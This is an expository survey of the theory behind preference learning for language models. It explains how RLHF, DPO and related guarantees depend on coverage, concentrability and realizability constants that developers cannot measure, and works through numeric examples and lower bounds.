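# Alignment guarantees that depend on unmeasured constants: coverage, concentrability and realizability in preference learning

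## What a preference-learning guarantee says, and which of its terms are unknown

Preference learning is a stage in training language models that comes after a model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers. Developers show people (or another AI system) two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model towards answers of the preferred kind. Theorists have proved mathematical guarantees that limit how far a model trained this way can fall short of a good one. These guarantees hold whenever their assumptions do, but the formula for the limit includes some quantities that a developer cannot observe, such as how highly people would value an answer that nobody has yet shown them.

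### From comparisons to a trained model

The mathematics represents a language model as a policy π, which gives each prompt x a probability distribution over whole responses y. A real model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) justifies treating the whole response as a single choice on the grounds that nothing random happens between tokens except the model's own sampling. Theorists call this a contextual bandit problem, in which each situation calls for one choice and yields one payoff.

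Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model after fine-tuning on example answers. In the standard pipeline, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay it out, π_ref writes two responses to each prompt and a human labeler picks one. The theory then needs an account of how people pick. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

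P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r*(x, y₁)) / [exp(r*(x, y₁)) + exp(r*(x, y₂))] = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂))

Here r* is the true reward, a number for how much people value response y to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Nobody can observe r*, but the model assumes that it exists and determines how likely people are to choose each response. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) calculates that when two responses differ by one unit of reward, the worse one still wins about 27% of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence. The model also rules out circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

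The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no choice probability, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level. Economists call this an identification problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. The ambiguity is harmless here because the shift doesn't change the best policy.

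Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two steps. The developer first fits a reward model r̂, normally a neural network, by choosing from some class of functions the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, that means maximizing

Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over the dataset. The developer then trains the policy to maximize

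E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

and y comes from π in both averages. This is also the objective on which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, and the developer sets β to decide how much movement costs. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses of the kind π_ref writes, and has little to go on elsewhere. A policy that drifts away can collect ever higher scores from r̂ while its true quality falls, which is over-optimization.

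Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two steps. For any reward function r, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has a known form:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalizer Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, the term in Z(x) cancels. What remains is an objective in the policy alone, and DPO maximizes it over the dataset:

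Σ log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)))

DPO uses no separate reward model and does not sample during training. It still has an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), so statements about reward error also apply to it.

### The form of the guarantee

J(π) is the true expected reward of a policy π, the average of r* over the responses it gives. The regret of a trained policy π̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂), where π* is the comparator, a good policy that the analyst chooses to measure against. The comparator need not be the best policy.

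Older analyses of reinforcement learning let the amount of data go to infinity while everything else stayed fixed. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that these results offer little guidance when the problem is enormous and the data are limited. A finite-sample bound instead holds for a stated amount of data. In the usual wording, given by Steier (2026) in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, the learned policy comes within ε of optimal after a specified number of trials, with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound allows a failure probability of δ because an unlucky batch of comparisons can mislead any method.

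In preference learning many such bounds fit one template:

regret ≤ constant × √(coverage × squared reward error)

The squared reward error is the average of (r̂ − r*)² over responses that π_ref writes, and collecting more comparisons reduces it. Coverage measures how poorly those responses represent the ones that matter, so smaller values are better. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for which the number of comparisons sufficient for a given regret grows in proportion to coverage, so a hundredfold increase in coverage raises that number a hundredfold.

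### Coverage and its relatives

A reward model learns from responses sampled from π_ref, while the guarantee concerns responses sampled from π*. The density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) connects the two. It is the probability of response y to prompt x under π divided by its probability under π_ref, and every coverage term is some summary of this ratio.

The coverage coefficient is the average density ratio over responses from π itself:

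C(π) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with y from π

The coverage coefficient C(π) equals 1 when the policies coincide and is larger otherwise. Uniform coverage is the largest density ratio over all responses, so it is never smaller than C(π). The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, C(π) is at least exp(KL). A KL measurement gives a lower bound on C(π) but no useful upper bound. Suppose π_ref gives some response a probability of one in a billion, and π raises that to 5% and scales all other probabilities down proportionally. The KL divergence is about 0.84, but the density ratio on that response is 50 million and the coverage coefficient is 2.5 million.

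*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer summary called the coverage profile, which is the probability, under a target distribution, that the target's density ratio to the model is at least N. In practice, N can be read as the number of responses drawn in best-of-N sampling, which keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Responses with a ratio far above N will rarely be among those drawn.

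All these definitions assume that the data come from π_ref. Developers often reuse comparisons between responses from other models, and Rashidinejad and Tian analyze that case. The ratio that governs reward error then has the distribution that produced the dataset in its denominator, so the data may not cover the trained model even if it stays close to the starting model.

### A case in which everything is known

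For example, a prompt might have three possible responses (common, uncommon and rare), to which π_ref gives probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If π* always gives the rare response, its density ratio there is 1/0.01 = 100. The coverage coefficient and uniform coverage are then both 100, because π* never gives any other response. (A comparator that gave the three responses probabilities 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50 would have a coverage coefficient of about 25 and uniform coverage of 50.) If the reward model's mean squared error under π_ref is 0.0001 and the constant is set to 1, the template gives √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1.

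Regret can reach that figure. Suppose the true rewards are 0.5 for the common response, 0.4 for the uncommon one and 0.6 for the rare one, and the reward model is correct except that it scores the rare one at 0.5. Since π_ref produces the rare response one time in a hundred, the mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, as required. The common and rare responses now tie under the reward model. A policy that breaks the tie in favor of the common response earns 0.5, while π* earns 0.6, so the first policy's regret is exactly 0.1.

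The same average error can also do much less damage. An error of size 0.01 on every response has the same mean square, but π* then meets an error of only 0.01. If the whole error sits on the common response, π* meets none at all. A developer who knew only the average under π_ref could not tell these situations apart, and the template has to allow for the worst of them. The step behind it is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

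average |error| under π* = E[(π*/π_ref) · |error|] ≤ √(E[(π*/π_ref)²] · E[error²])

with all the averages on the right, and the one in the middle, taken under π_ref. The average of the squared ratio under π_ref is the coverage coefficient of π*. The two sides are equal when the error is proportional to the density ratio, which is what putting it all on the rare response achieves.

If the rare response is rarer still, one in a million, and the mean squared error stays at 0.0001, the template gives √(1,000,000 × 0.0001) = 10. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is true but vacuous.

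### Covering one policy or all of them

In the example the reward model underrated a good response. It can also overrate a poor one, with different consequences. Suppose the probabilities are the original ones, but the rare response has a true reward of 0.41 and the reward model scores it at 0.51. The mean squared error is again 0.0001. The best policy now always gives the common response, for which coverage is only 1/0.90, or about 1.1, and the template yields roughly 0.011. But a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response gives the rare one and loses 0.09.

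The damage came from an error on responses that the trained policy came to favor, and coverage of π* does not limit that error. One remedy is to require that the data cover every policy that training might produce. Theorists call this global (or all-policy) concentrability, after the older name for coverage constants in reinforcement learning. The other remedy is pessimism, which discounts the estimated reward of responses with little data. A modest discount on the rare response keeps the learner on the common one. A guarantee that requires the data to cover only π* assumes single-policy concentrability.

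The gap between the two requirements can be very large. Song and colleagues define global coverage through the largest density ratio between any policy and π_ref. If every policy is allowed, including those that always give one fixed response, this ratio is one divided by the smallest probability π_ref gives any response. In the example, that is 100. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses 100 tokens long, there are about 10^470 possible responses, so the least likely has a probability of at most about 10^−470 and the constant is at least about 10^470. They also define an intermediate condition, local coverage, which bounds the ratio only for policies within a chosen KL divergence of π_ref.

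### Realizability

The template also assumes realizability, which means that the class of reward functions contains r*, or that the class of policies contains the ideal regularized policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues treat these as two versions of one assumption in their setting, because the substitution that turns rewards into policies converts one into the other. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a weaker version, which only requires the class to capture how responses to the same prompt differ. They define the misspecification error as the smallest mean squared error that any function in the class achieves.

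In the earlier example, the true rewards are 0.5 for the common response, 0.4 for the uncommon one and 0.6 for the rare one. If the reward class can only give the uncommon and rare responses the same score, the best shared score under π_ref's weighting is 0.42. That leaves a mean squared error of 0.00036 even with unlimited data. It also ranks the rare response below the common one, so a policy that follows the scores has a regret of 0.1 no matter how many labels the developer collects.

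### Which terms a developer can know

The terms in these bounds fall into three groups.

| Term | Status | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | Chosen | The developer's labeling budget |
| Regularization strength β | Chosen | A setting fixed before training |
| Log-probability of a given response | Measurable | Running the model on that response |
| KL divergence of the trained policy from π_ref | Measurable | Averaging log density ratios over the trained policy's own responses |
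| Coverage of π* | Unobserved | Would require π* itself |
| Error against true human reward | Unobserved | Would require r*; labels record only noisy choices |
| Realizability | Unobserved | Would require knowing whether the class contains r* or the ideal policy |

Whether a density ratio can be measured depends on access to the models involved. Anyone with the log-probabilities of two models can compute the ratio for any given response, but nobody has the policy π*. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen et al.) similarly notes that the coverage profile cannot be estimated in general, because it depends on the unknown density of the data distribution, except when the data come from a teacher network whose log-probabilities are available.

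Choosing β well can require knowing the unobserved terms. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze a method with a stricter penalty than KL divergence. Up to constant factors, its regret is at most √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β, where C is the coverage of π* and ε² is the squared reward error. They recommend setting β near √(ε²/C) and acknowledge that both quantities may be unknown. In the three-response example, where π* always gives the rare response, the recommended β is 0.001 and the sum is 0.3. A developer who assumed that C was 1 when it was 100 would set β to 0.01, and the sum would be 1.11, which is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1.

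## What the coverage theorems prove

How much a dataset must cover depends on the training method. Theorists have proved guarantees for DPO when π_ref covers every policy, for RLHF when it covers the policies within some KL divergence of itself, and for pessimistic methods when it covers only the comparator, the policy that the learned one is measured against. The guarantees that require less coverage need extra assumptions and, for some methods, computations that are infeasible on a large model.

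### DPO and global coverage

Song and colleagues assume that the mean squared error of DPO's implicit reward r̂, taken over responses from π_ref, is at most ε². They score policies by the penalized objective J_β(π) = E[r*] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) and compare DPO with π*, the policy that maximizes it. If no policy's density ratio to π_ref exceeds C_glo, DPO's score falls short of π*'s by at most a constant times C_glo · ε.

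The proof is short. DPO's policy exactly maximizes the penalized objective for its own implicit reward, so it scores at least as well as π* when r̂ stands in for r*. Write e = r* − r̂ for the error. The KL terms cancel, which leaves

J_β(π*) − J_β(π_DPO) ≤ E[e(y₁) − e(y₂)], with y₁ from π* and y₂ from π_DPO

An average is never larger than the root mean square, so it is enough to bound the mean square of e(y₁) − e(y₂). If both responses came from π_ref, that mean square would be at most 2ε². Drawing them from π* and π_DPO instead multiplies it by at most C_glo for each response, or C_glo² in all. Taking the square root shows that the average of e(y₁) − e(y₂) is at most √2 · C_glo · ε.

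This argument gives a looser bound than necessary. In the earlier three-response example, C_glo is 100, so with ε = 0.01 the bound is 1.41, which is more than the whole reward range. Bounding the errors on y₁ and y₂ separately gives 2√C_glo · ε, which is 0.2. Part of a bound's dependence on coverage can therefore come from the proof technique, and an upper bound alone doesn't show how much.

### How DPO can fail without it

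Song and colleagues show that DPO needs global coverage by constructing a case with one prompt and three responses. π_ref only ever produces the first two. If the rewards are shifted so that the normalizer Z is 1, a policy whose implicit reward is too low by exactly ε on both of those responses has a mean squared error of ε², so it meets the accuracy assumption. The implicit reward is β times the logarithm of a density ratio, so lowering it by ε multiplies a response's probability by e^(−ε/β). The first two responses therefore lose a total probability of 1 − e^(−ε/β), which has to go to the third.

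With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets 9.5% of the probability. Since π_ref never produces it, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized objective is minus infinity. The error assumption does not rule this out, because it only limits an average over π_ref's responses, which never include the third.

The infinity is somewhat artificial, since a language model normally gives every response at least a tiny probability. Suppose instead that π_ref gives the third response a probability of one in a billion, that its true reward is one unit below the others, and that the other two are equally good. The same policy then has a regret of about 0.26 on the penalized objective, of which roughly 0.17 is the KL penalty and the rest is lost reward. That is a large loss from a reward error of 0.01. A dataset of ordinary size would almost certainly contain no example of the third response,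 which causes the loss.

The proposition shows that some policy meeting the accuracy assumption fails, but not that training on DPO's objective will find that policy. Global coverage is necessary for a guarantee that relies only on average accuracy under π_ref. Song and colleagues point out that the usual claim of equivalence between DPO and RLHF relies on the much stronger assumption that the learned reward is correct for every response.

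### Online RLHF and the KL ball

RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model's scores stay within fixed limits −R′ and R′. The reference policy π_ref has no KL penalty, so it scores at least −R′. The trained policy scores at most R′ before its penalty, and after the penalty it must score at least as high as π_ref. Its KL divergence from π_ref is therefore at most 2R′/β. The DPO proof then works for RLHF, with C_glo replaced by the largest density ratio of any policy within that KL divergence of π_ref.

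Song and colleagues defend the extra assumption because developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores. They concede that a reward model with unlimited scores would fail on the same three responses. DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. They propose a hybrid method that adds a KL penalty, computed on the model's own samples, to DPO.

The local constant is never larger than the global one, but it can be nearly as large. Take R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, which gives the ball a radius of 20, and suppose the least likely 100-token response has probability 10^−470. A policy that gives this response 1.8% of its probability and otherwise copies π_ref has a KL divergence just under 20. Its density ratio is about 10^468, so the local constant is within a factor of about 55 of the global one. Song and colleagues recognize that limited KL still allows enormous ratios, so they assume that the local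 constant is reasonably small. The separation between the two methods is sharpest when π_ref gives some responses zero probability, since the two constants can be almost equally useless when those probabilities are tiny but nonzero.

A tighter bound is possible because the RLHF policy, unlike an arbitrary member of the ball, has the form π_ref · exp(r̂/β)/Z. Its density ratio therefore cannot exceed exp(2R′/β), which is about 485 million with these settings. That is far smaller than 10^468 but still much too large to be a useful multiplier of reward error.

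### Why the KL penalty is too weak

The reward error that a trained policy π̂ can exploit is at most √C(π̂) · ε, where C(π̂) is its coverage coefficient. A penalty protects the policy if it grows at least as fast as this bound, but KL divergence grows more slowly. In the earlier example of the one-in-a-billion response, the KL divergence was only 0.84 but the coverage coefficient was 2.5 million. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the penalty is 0.084 and the bound on exploitable error is about 16, far above any reward range near 1.

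Huang, Zhan and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence:

D(π‖π_ref) = ½ E[(π/π_ref − 1)²] = ½ (C(π) − 1), with y from π_ref

Up to constants, this charges the policy directly for its coverage coefficient. The most it can gain from reward error, after paying a penalty of β · C(π̂), is

√C(π̂) · ε − β · C(π̂) ≤ ε²/(4β)

The right-hand side doesn't contain C(π̂), so the inequality holds however far π̂ moves from π_ref. The only coverage term in the final bound is the comparator's, which remains because the penalty also makes it harder to select a good policy far from π_ref.

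The χPO algorithm needs little new code. DPO's objective contains the logarithm of a density ratio z, and χPO replaces log z with z + log z, with clipping to limit extreme values. The logarithm stays because it keeps every probability above zero, which the conversion from rewards to policies requires. With a reward range of R, the ideal policy under the resulting penalty has density ratios of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are 11 and about 22,000.

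With n comparisons, a policy class Π and a suitable β, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

regret ≤ constant · V · e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ)/n)

Here V limits the differences between implicit rewards, which a developer can measure and clip. Realizability is still an assumption, because the class must contain the ideal policy under the new penalty. The suitable β also depends on C(π*). Huang, Zhan and colleagues give a choice of β that doesn't require knowing C(π*), but then C(π*) moves outside the square root, and the sufficient number of comparisons grows with its square. If C(π*) is 100, that number is 100 times what it would be if the developer knew C(π*).

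An example with four responses and n comparisons illustrates the difference. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a worthless one otherwise. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but the reward class allows either one to be the better response. With a probability of about 13%, neither rare response appears in the data, and the fitted reward model may then favor the wrong one.

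With n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, DPO's policy then gives the wrong rare response half the time and has a regret of 0.25 against the safe one. Smaller values of β give worse results. χPO's regret can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, because its policy gives the wrong response little probability. Doubling β to 0.145 lowers DPO's regret on this example to about 0.03, but a β of that size makes the policy too conservative on other problems. The paper also has a more elaborate construction in which no β works. Adding an imitation loss to DPO, another proposed remedy, fails there too.

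The result depends on the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that when preferences need not come from a reward function, no method can have a guarantee based on coverage of the comparator alone.

### Coverage relative to a class of reward functions

Density ratios treat every response as a separate thing to learn about. A real reward model generalizes, so labels on some responses carry information about others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for linear rewards, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). The vector φ holds d known features of a response, such as the activations in a language model's last layer, and training estimates only the weights θ. When the compared pairs vary in every relevant direction, their pessimistic method satisfies

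regret ≤ constant · (1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖

The matrix Σ records the directions in which the features of compared responses differ, φ* is the average feature vector of the comparator's responses, and γ depends on the reward range. The vector v is any fixed baseline, included because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

The final factor measures coverage, and it can be small even when the density ratio is infinite. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and every comparison is between the first and second. The third response never appears in the dataset, but the comparisons determine the only weight to be learned, which fixes the third response's reward. With the first response as the baseline, the coverage factor is 2.

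A developer can also partly compute this quantity. Σ comes from the dataset, and the developer can estimate a given policy's average features by sampling from it. The comparator is unknown, but the developer could check many candidates. This is possible because the analysis assumes that true reward is exactly linear in features fixed in advance. If the third response is bad for a reason the feature misses, the guarantee doesn't apply, even with a coverage factor of 2. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI also adjusted the features while learning the reward for InstructGPT, its early model trained with RLHF, which their analysis leaves out.

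They also show that more data may not reduce the loss of a method without pessimism. In a linear problem with four responses, always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward gives an average loss of at least 0.1 for every sample size n above 1. On the same problem, the pessimistic method's loss falls in proportion to 1/√n.

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to any class of reward functions. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of two errors over all functions r in the class. The numerator is r's average error in judging the comparator's responses against a baseline. The denominator is r's root-mean-square error on pairs like those in the dataset. The coefficient therefore measures how badly a function that fits the data can still misjudge the comparator.

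If the class contains every possible function, the coefficient can be as large as the square root of uniform coverage. For linear rewards, it is no larger than the factor in Zhu and colleagues' bound. Zhan and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times this coefficient times κ√(log(𝒩/δ)/n), where 𝒩 measures the size of the class and κ, like 1/γ, depends on the reward range. This bound also requires the class to contain r*.

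The definition contains r*, so nobody can evaluate it directly. Under realizability, replacing r* with a second function from the class and taking the largest ratio over all pairs would give a valid upper bound, but for neural networks that means searching over every pair of networks. The learning method has a similar difficulty. It keeps all the reward functions that explain the labels nearly as well as the best one, then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case score under those functions. Zhan and colleagues describe this step as computationally hard in general and suggest a penalized approximation for practical use.

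Zhan and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that when people compare whole sequences, coverage of the separate steps does not suffice. On some problems with good step-by-step coverage, regret stays above a fixed level no matter how many comparisons the learner has, even though the true reward is a sum of rewards for the steps. A guarantee therefore cannot rest solely on density ratios for single tokens, which are far smaller than ratios for whole responses. A ratio of 1.1 per token can compound over 100 tokens to 1.1^100, or about 14,000.

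### The reward range

Several of these bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is steep when two responses are about equally good and nearly flat when one is much better. On the flat part, a large change in the reward gap barely changes how often the better response wins, so labels provide little information about the size of the gap.

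In Zhan and colleagues' theorem, κ is one divided by the smallest slope of the curve over the allowed range. For Bradley-Terry, κ is about 5 when rewards span 1 unit, 150 when they span 5, and 22,000 when they span 10. The number of comparisons that suffices grows with κ², so moving from a range of 1 to a range of 10 multiplies it by nearly 19 million, other things being equal. The factors 1/γ in Zhu and colleagues' bound and e^(2R) in the guarantee for χPO arise for the same reason. The theorems of Song and colleagues have no such factor only because they take the reward error as given. The number of labels needed to reach that error still grows exponentially with the reward range.

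Huang, Zhan and colleagues call the exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. That seems right for estimating a large gap directly, but a learner doesn't always need that estimate. If one response is 10 units better than another, a single comparison picks the better one more than 99.99% of the time, even though the size of the gap is hard to learn.

Intermediate responses help even with estimating the size of the gap. Estimating a gap of 10 to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million direct comparisons. If a third response lies halfway between the two, comparing it with each of them gives the same precision with about 60,000 comparisons in total. A developer who can choose which pairs to label can therefore avoid much of the labeling. A developer with a fixed dataset can't do this, but κ still overstates the difficulty if most of the recorded pairs are close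 in quality, because it treats every pair as if it were on the flattest part of the curve.

### A limit on every algorithm

Upper bounds leave open whether coverage really matters or whether the proofs are wasteful, as the one for DPO partly is. A lower bound by Huang, Block and colleagues settles the main question. They fix a prompt and a reference policy, and consider any algorithm that can sample from π_ref, compute its probabilities and query a reward model with mean squared error ε². For any coverage level C of at least 16 that some policy attains, there is a true reward, a reward model and a comparator with coverage at most C for which

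regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

A simplified example shows why. Suppose π_ref gives each of two rare responses a probability of 1/C, and the reward model scores them equally. One is actually better by √C · ε, but the algorithm has no information about which. The reward model's mean squared error is (1/C) · C · ε² = ε², as required. A comparator that always gives the better response has coverage C. The algorithm can do no better than choose each response half the time, so it loses at least half the difference in one of the two possible cases. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the difference is 0.1 and the loss is at least 0.05.

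Given this lower bound, no new proof or algorithm can remove the dependence on coverage for every problem. Chi-squared methods have an upper bound of the same form, so √(C · ε²) is the correct worst-case rate up to a constant. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar match for linear rewards. When their coverage factor can be as large as Λ and there is enough data, no method can improve on Λ√(d/n) by more than a constant factor on every problem.

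The lower bound is much less informative about any particular model, because the true reward in its proof is chosen after the algorithm is known, with all the error placed where it does the most harm. Huang, Block and colleagues accept that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, which would make their bounds conservative. The result also doesn't apply to a developer who can collect new labels on the two rare responses, since a few labels could show which is better.

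### Best-of-N and the choice of N

Best-of-N sampling shows how an unknown constant can change practical advice. The method has one setting, the number of responses drawn. Drawing more makes it likelier that a good one is among them, and also likelier that a bad one with an inflated score is. For rewards between 0 and R, Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √(N · ε²)

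provided that N is at least a constant times C · log(R/ε). The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. Setting the unspecified constants to 1, with R = 1 and a root-mean-square reward error ε of 0.01, gives these values:

| Coverage C | Smallest N the theorem allows | Best N | Bound at the best N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | about 440 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 461 | about 2,000 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 4,605 | about 9,500 | 1.46 |

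Regret cannot exceed 1 here, so the last bound is vacuous even with the ideal N. If a developer assumed a coverage of 10 and drew 440 responses, but the true coverage was 1,000, N would be below the minimum and there would be no guarantee. Overestimating coverage also weakens the guarantee. Drawing 9,500 responses when coverage is 10 raises the bound from 0.31 to 0.98, because the extra samples mostly add chances to find an error in the reward model. The true constants would change all these numbers, but the best N would still grow roughly as C^(2/3).

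Knowing the coverage coefficient might not be enough to choose N. If uniform coverage is also 10, a sharper theorem applies, and N = 46 already gives a bound of about 0.08. The recommended N changes almost tenfold depending on whether the largest density ratio is close to the average one. Huang, Block and colleagues expect the two to differ widely in general, but not on tasks where answers are either right or wrong.

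The rising term in the bound is not an artefact of the proof either. For any N, they construct a problem with low coverage on which best-of-N's regret is at least about √(N · ε²), up to logarithmic factors. They also show that no choice of N can guarantee a regret much below ε^(2/3), which is about 0.05 here. A chi-squared penalty, however, can reduce the regret to the order of ε when coverage is low.

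At a coverage of 1,000, the upper bound on the chi-squared method's loss is about 0.95, assuming the bound's constants are 1 and the penalty is tuned perfectly. The lower bound is 0.08, meaning that there is some problem on which every algorithm loses at least that much. Even a developer who knew both the coverage and the reward error would face this twelvefold gap between the bounds.

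## Realizability: whether the model class contains the truth

Besides coverage, most guarantees in preference learning assume realizability, meaning that the reward class contains r* or the policy class contains the ideal policy. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Both require that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula for some r*, because otherwise no such r* exists.

Some analyses merge these assumptions. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes that the policy class contains a target policy π*, and that people prefer response a to response b with probability π*(a)^γ / (π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ) for some constant γ. With adequate coverage, the learned policy's KL error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the formula implies that if people are indifferent between two responses, π* must give them equal probability. The usual objective would instead keep the ratio of their probabilities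 under π_ref.

### What training loss leaves open

Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 70% of new comparisons. The raters may be noisy, choosing the better response 70% of the time in every pair, while the model always scores the better response higher. No model could then predict better. Or the raters may be perfectly consistent, while the model uses only a feature, such as length, that matches their choice in 70% of pairs. If the model always gives the response it scores higher a 70% chance of winning, its average log loss is 0.61 in both cases, and its probabilities are equally well calibrated.

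If the raters are noisy, a policy that follows the model always gives the better of two responses, but if they are consistent, it gives the worse one 30% of the time, however many labels the developer buys. A larger model that reached 85% would rule out the noisy explanation. Failing to find such a model would not confirm that explanation, because every model tried might miss the same thing.

Repeated labels can distinguish the two cases. If two raters label each pair independently, they agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time in the noisy case and always in the consistent one. For an agreement rate of a, the best possible accuracy at predicting one label lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. It reaches the upper bound when all pairs are equally hard, and the lower bound when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

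In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. By the formula above, the best possible accuracy at predicting these people's choices is between 68% and 80%. This range is rough because the formula ignores the option of rating two responses about equal, and the sampling error on the 68% is at least five percentage points.

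Researchers can pay people to label some pairs repeatedly and estimate the noise floor for those pairs. If the repeated labels come from different people, the agreement rate depends on both each person's inconsistency and real differences of opinion.

### Which method suffers when a class is wrong

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and drops the other two assumptions. It compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimization, scoring each policy by true reward minus the KL penalty. It also considers online DPO, which collects new comparisons on responses from the model being trained.

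| Reward class contains r*? | Policy class contains the ideal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the ideal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse, even online |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the ideal policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and the two classes are equivalent | RLHF and DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one class is larger | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

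The result in the second row arises because, even with unlimited data, DPO picks the policy that best predicts labels on π_ref's responses, which need not be the available policy with the highest value. For example, suppose π_ref gives three equally good responses probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The ideal policy is π_ref itself, but the class contains only two others, with probabilities (0.77, 0.22, 0.01) and (0.202, 0.198, 0.60).

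With β = 0.1, the second policy predicts the labels better, because its implicit reward is wrong only on pairs that include the rare response, which make up 2% of the data. DPO therefore selects it and loses 0.21 on the penalized objective. RLHF uses the correct, equal rewards, so it selects the other policy and loses 0.016. The 0.21 loss depends on poor coverage as well as misspecification, because it comes from a response that π_ref rarely generates.

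Shi and colleagues also argue that a policy class is more likely to be misspecified than a reward class of the same size. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a policy writes one token at a time, so each token's probability must reflect the rewards of all the ways π_ref might continue. They prove that, for this reason, DPO can need more data than RLHF even when both classes contain the truth. In one problem where the reward depends on only k of d features, RLHF's squared reward error after n comparisons is at most about √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least about d/n. Ignoring constants, these bounds establish an advantage for RLHF only when n is below roughly d²/(k log d), which is about 200,000 comparisons if d is 4,096 and k is 10.

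Their experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated another GPT-2 model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the weak policy and DPO with the weak reward model, as the table predicts. The experimenters could test this because they chose the true reward, but a developer working with human preferences doesn't know which row of the table applies.

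### Learning without realizability

Statisticians often avoid assuming realizability by aiming only to match the best model in the class, an approach called agnostic learning. This works well for ordinary classification but is harder for sequences of decisions. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post on open problems, describes a binary tree with a reward hidden at one leaf. With 20 decisions, there are about a million possible paths. The amount of data required for classification depends on the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 14, but a learner searching the tree may have to try on the order of a million paths. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the number of samples can grow exponentially with the number of decisions even when some data distribution would cover every policy well.

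Treating a whole response as one decision avoids that problem. If both responses in each pair come from π_ref, a developer can weight each win by π/π_ref to estimate how often any policy π would beat π_ref. This requires neither a reward class nor the Bradley-Terry formula. The noise in the estimate depends on the coverage coefficient of π, so comparing a class of policies this way requires data that covers all of them. The estimate is also a win rate, so it doesn't show how much better the winning responses are.

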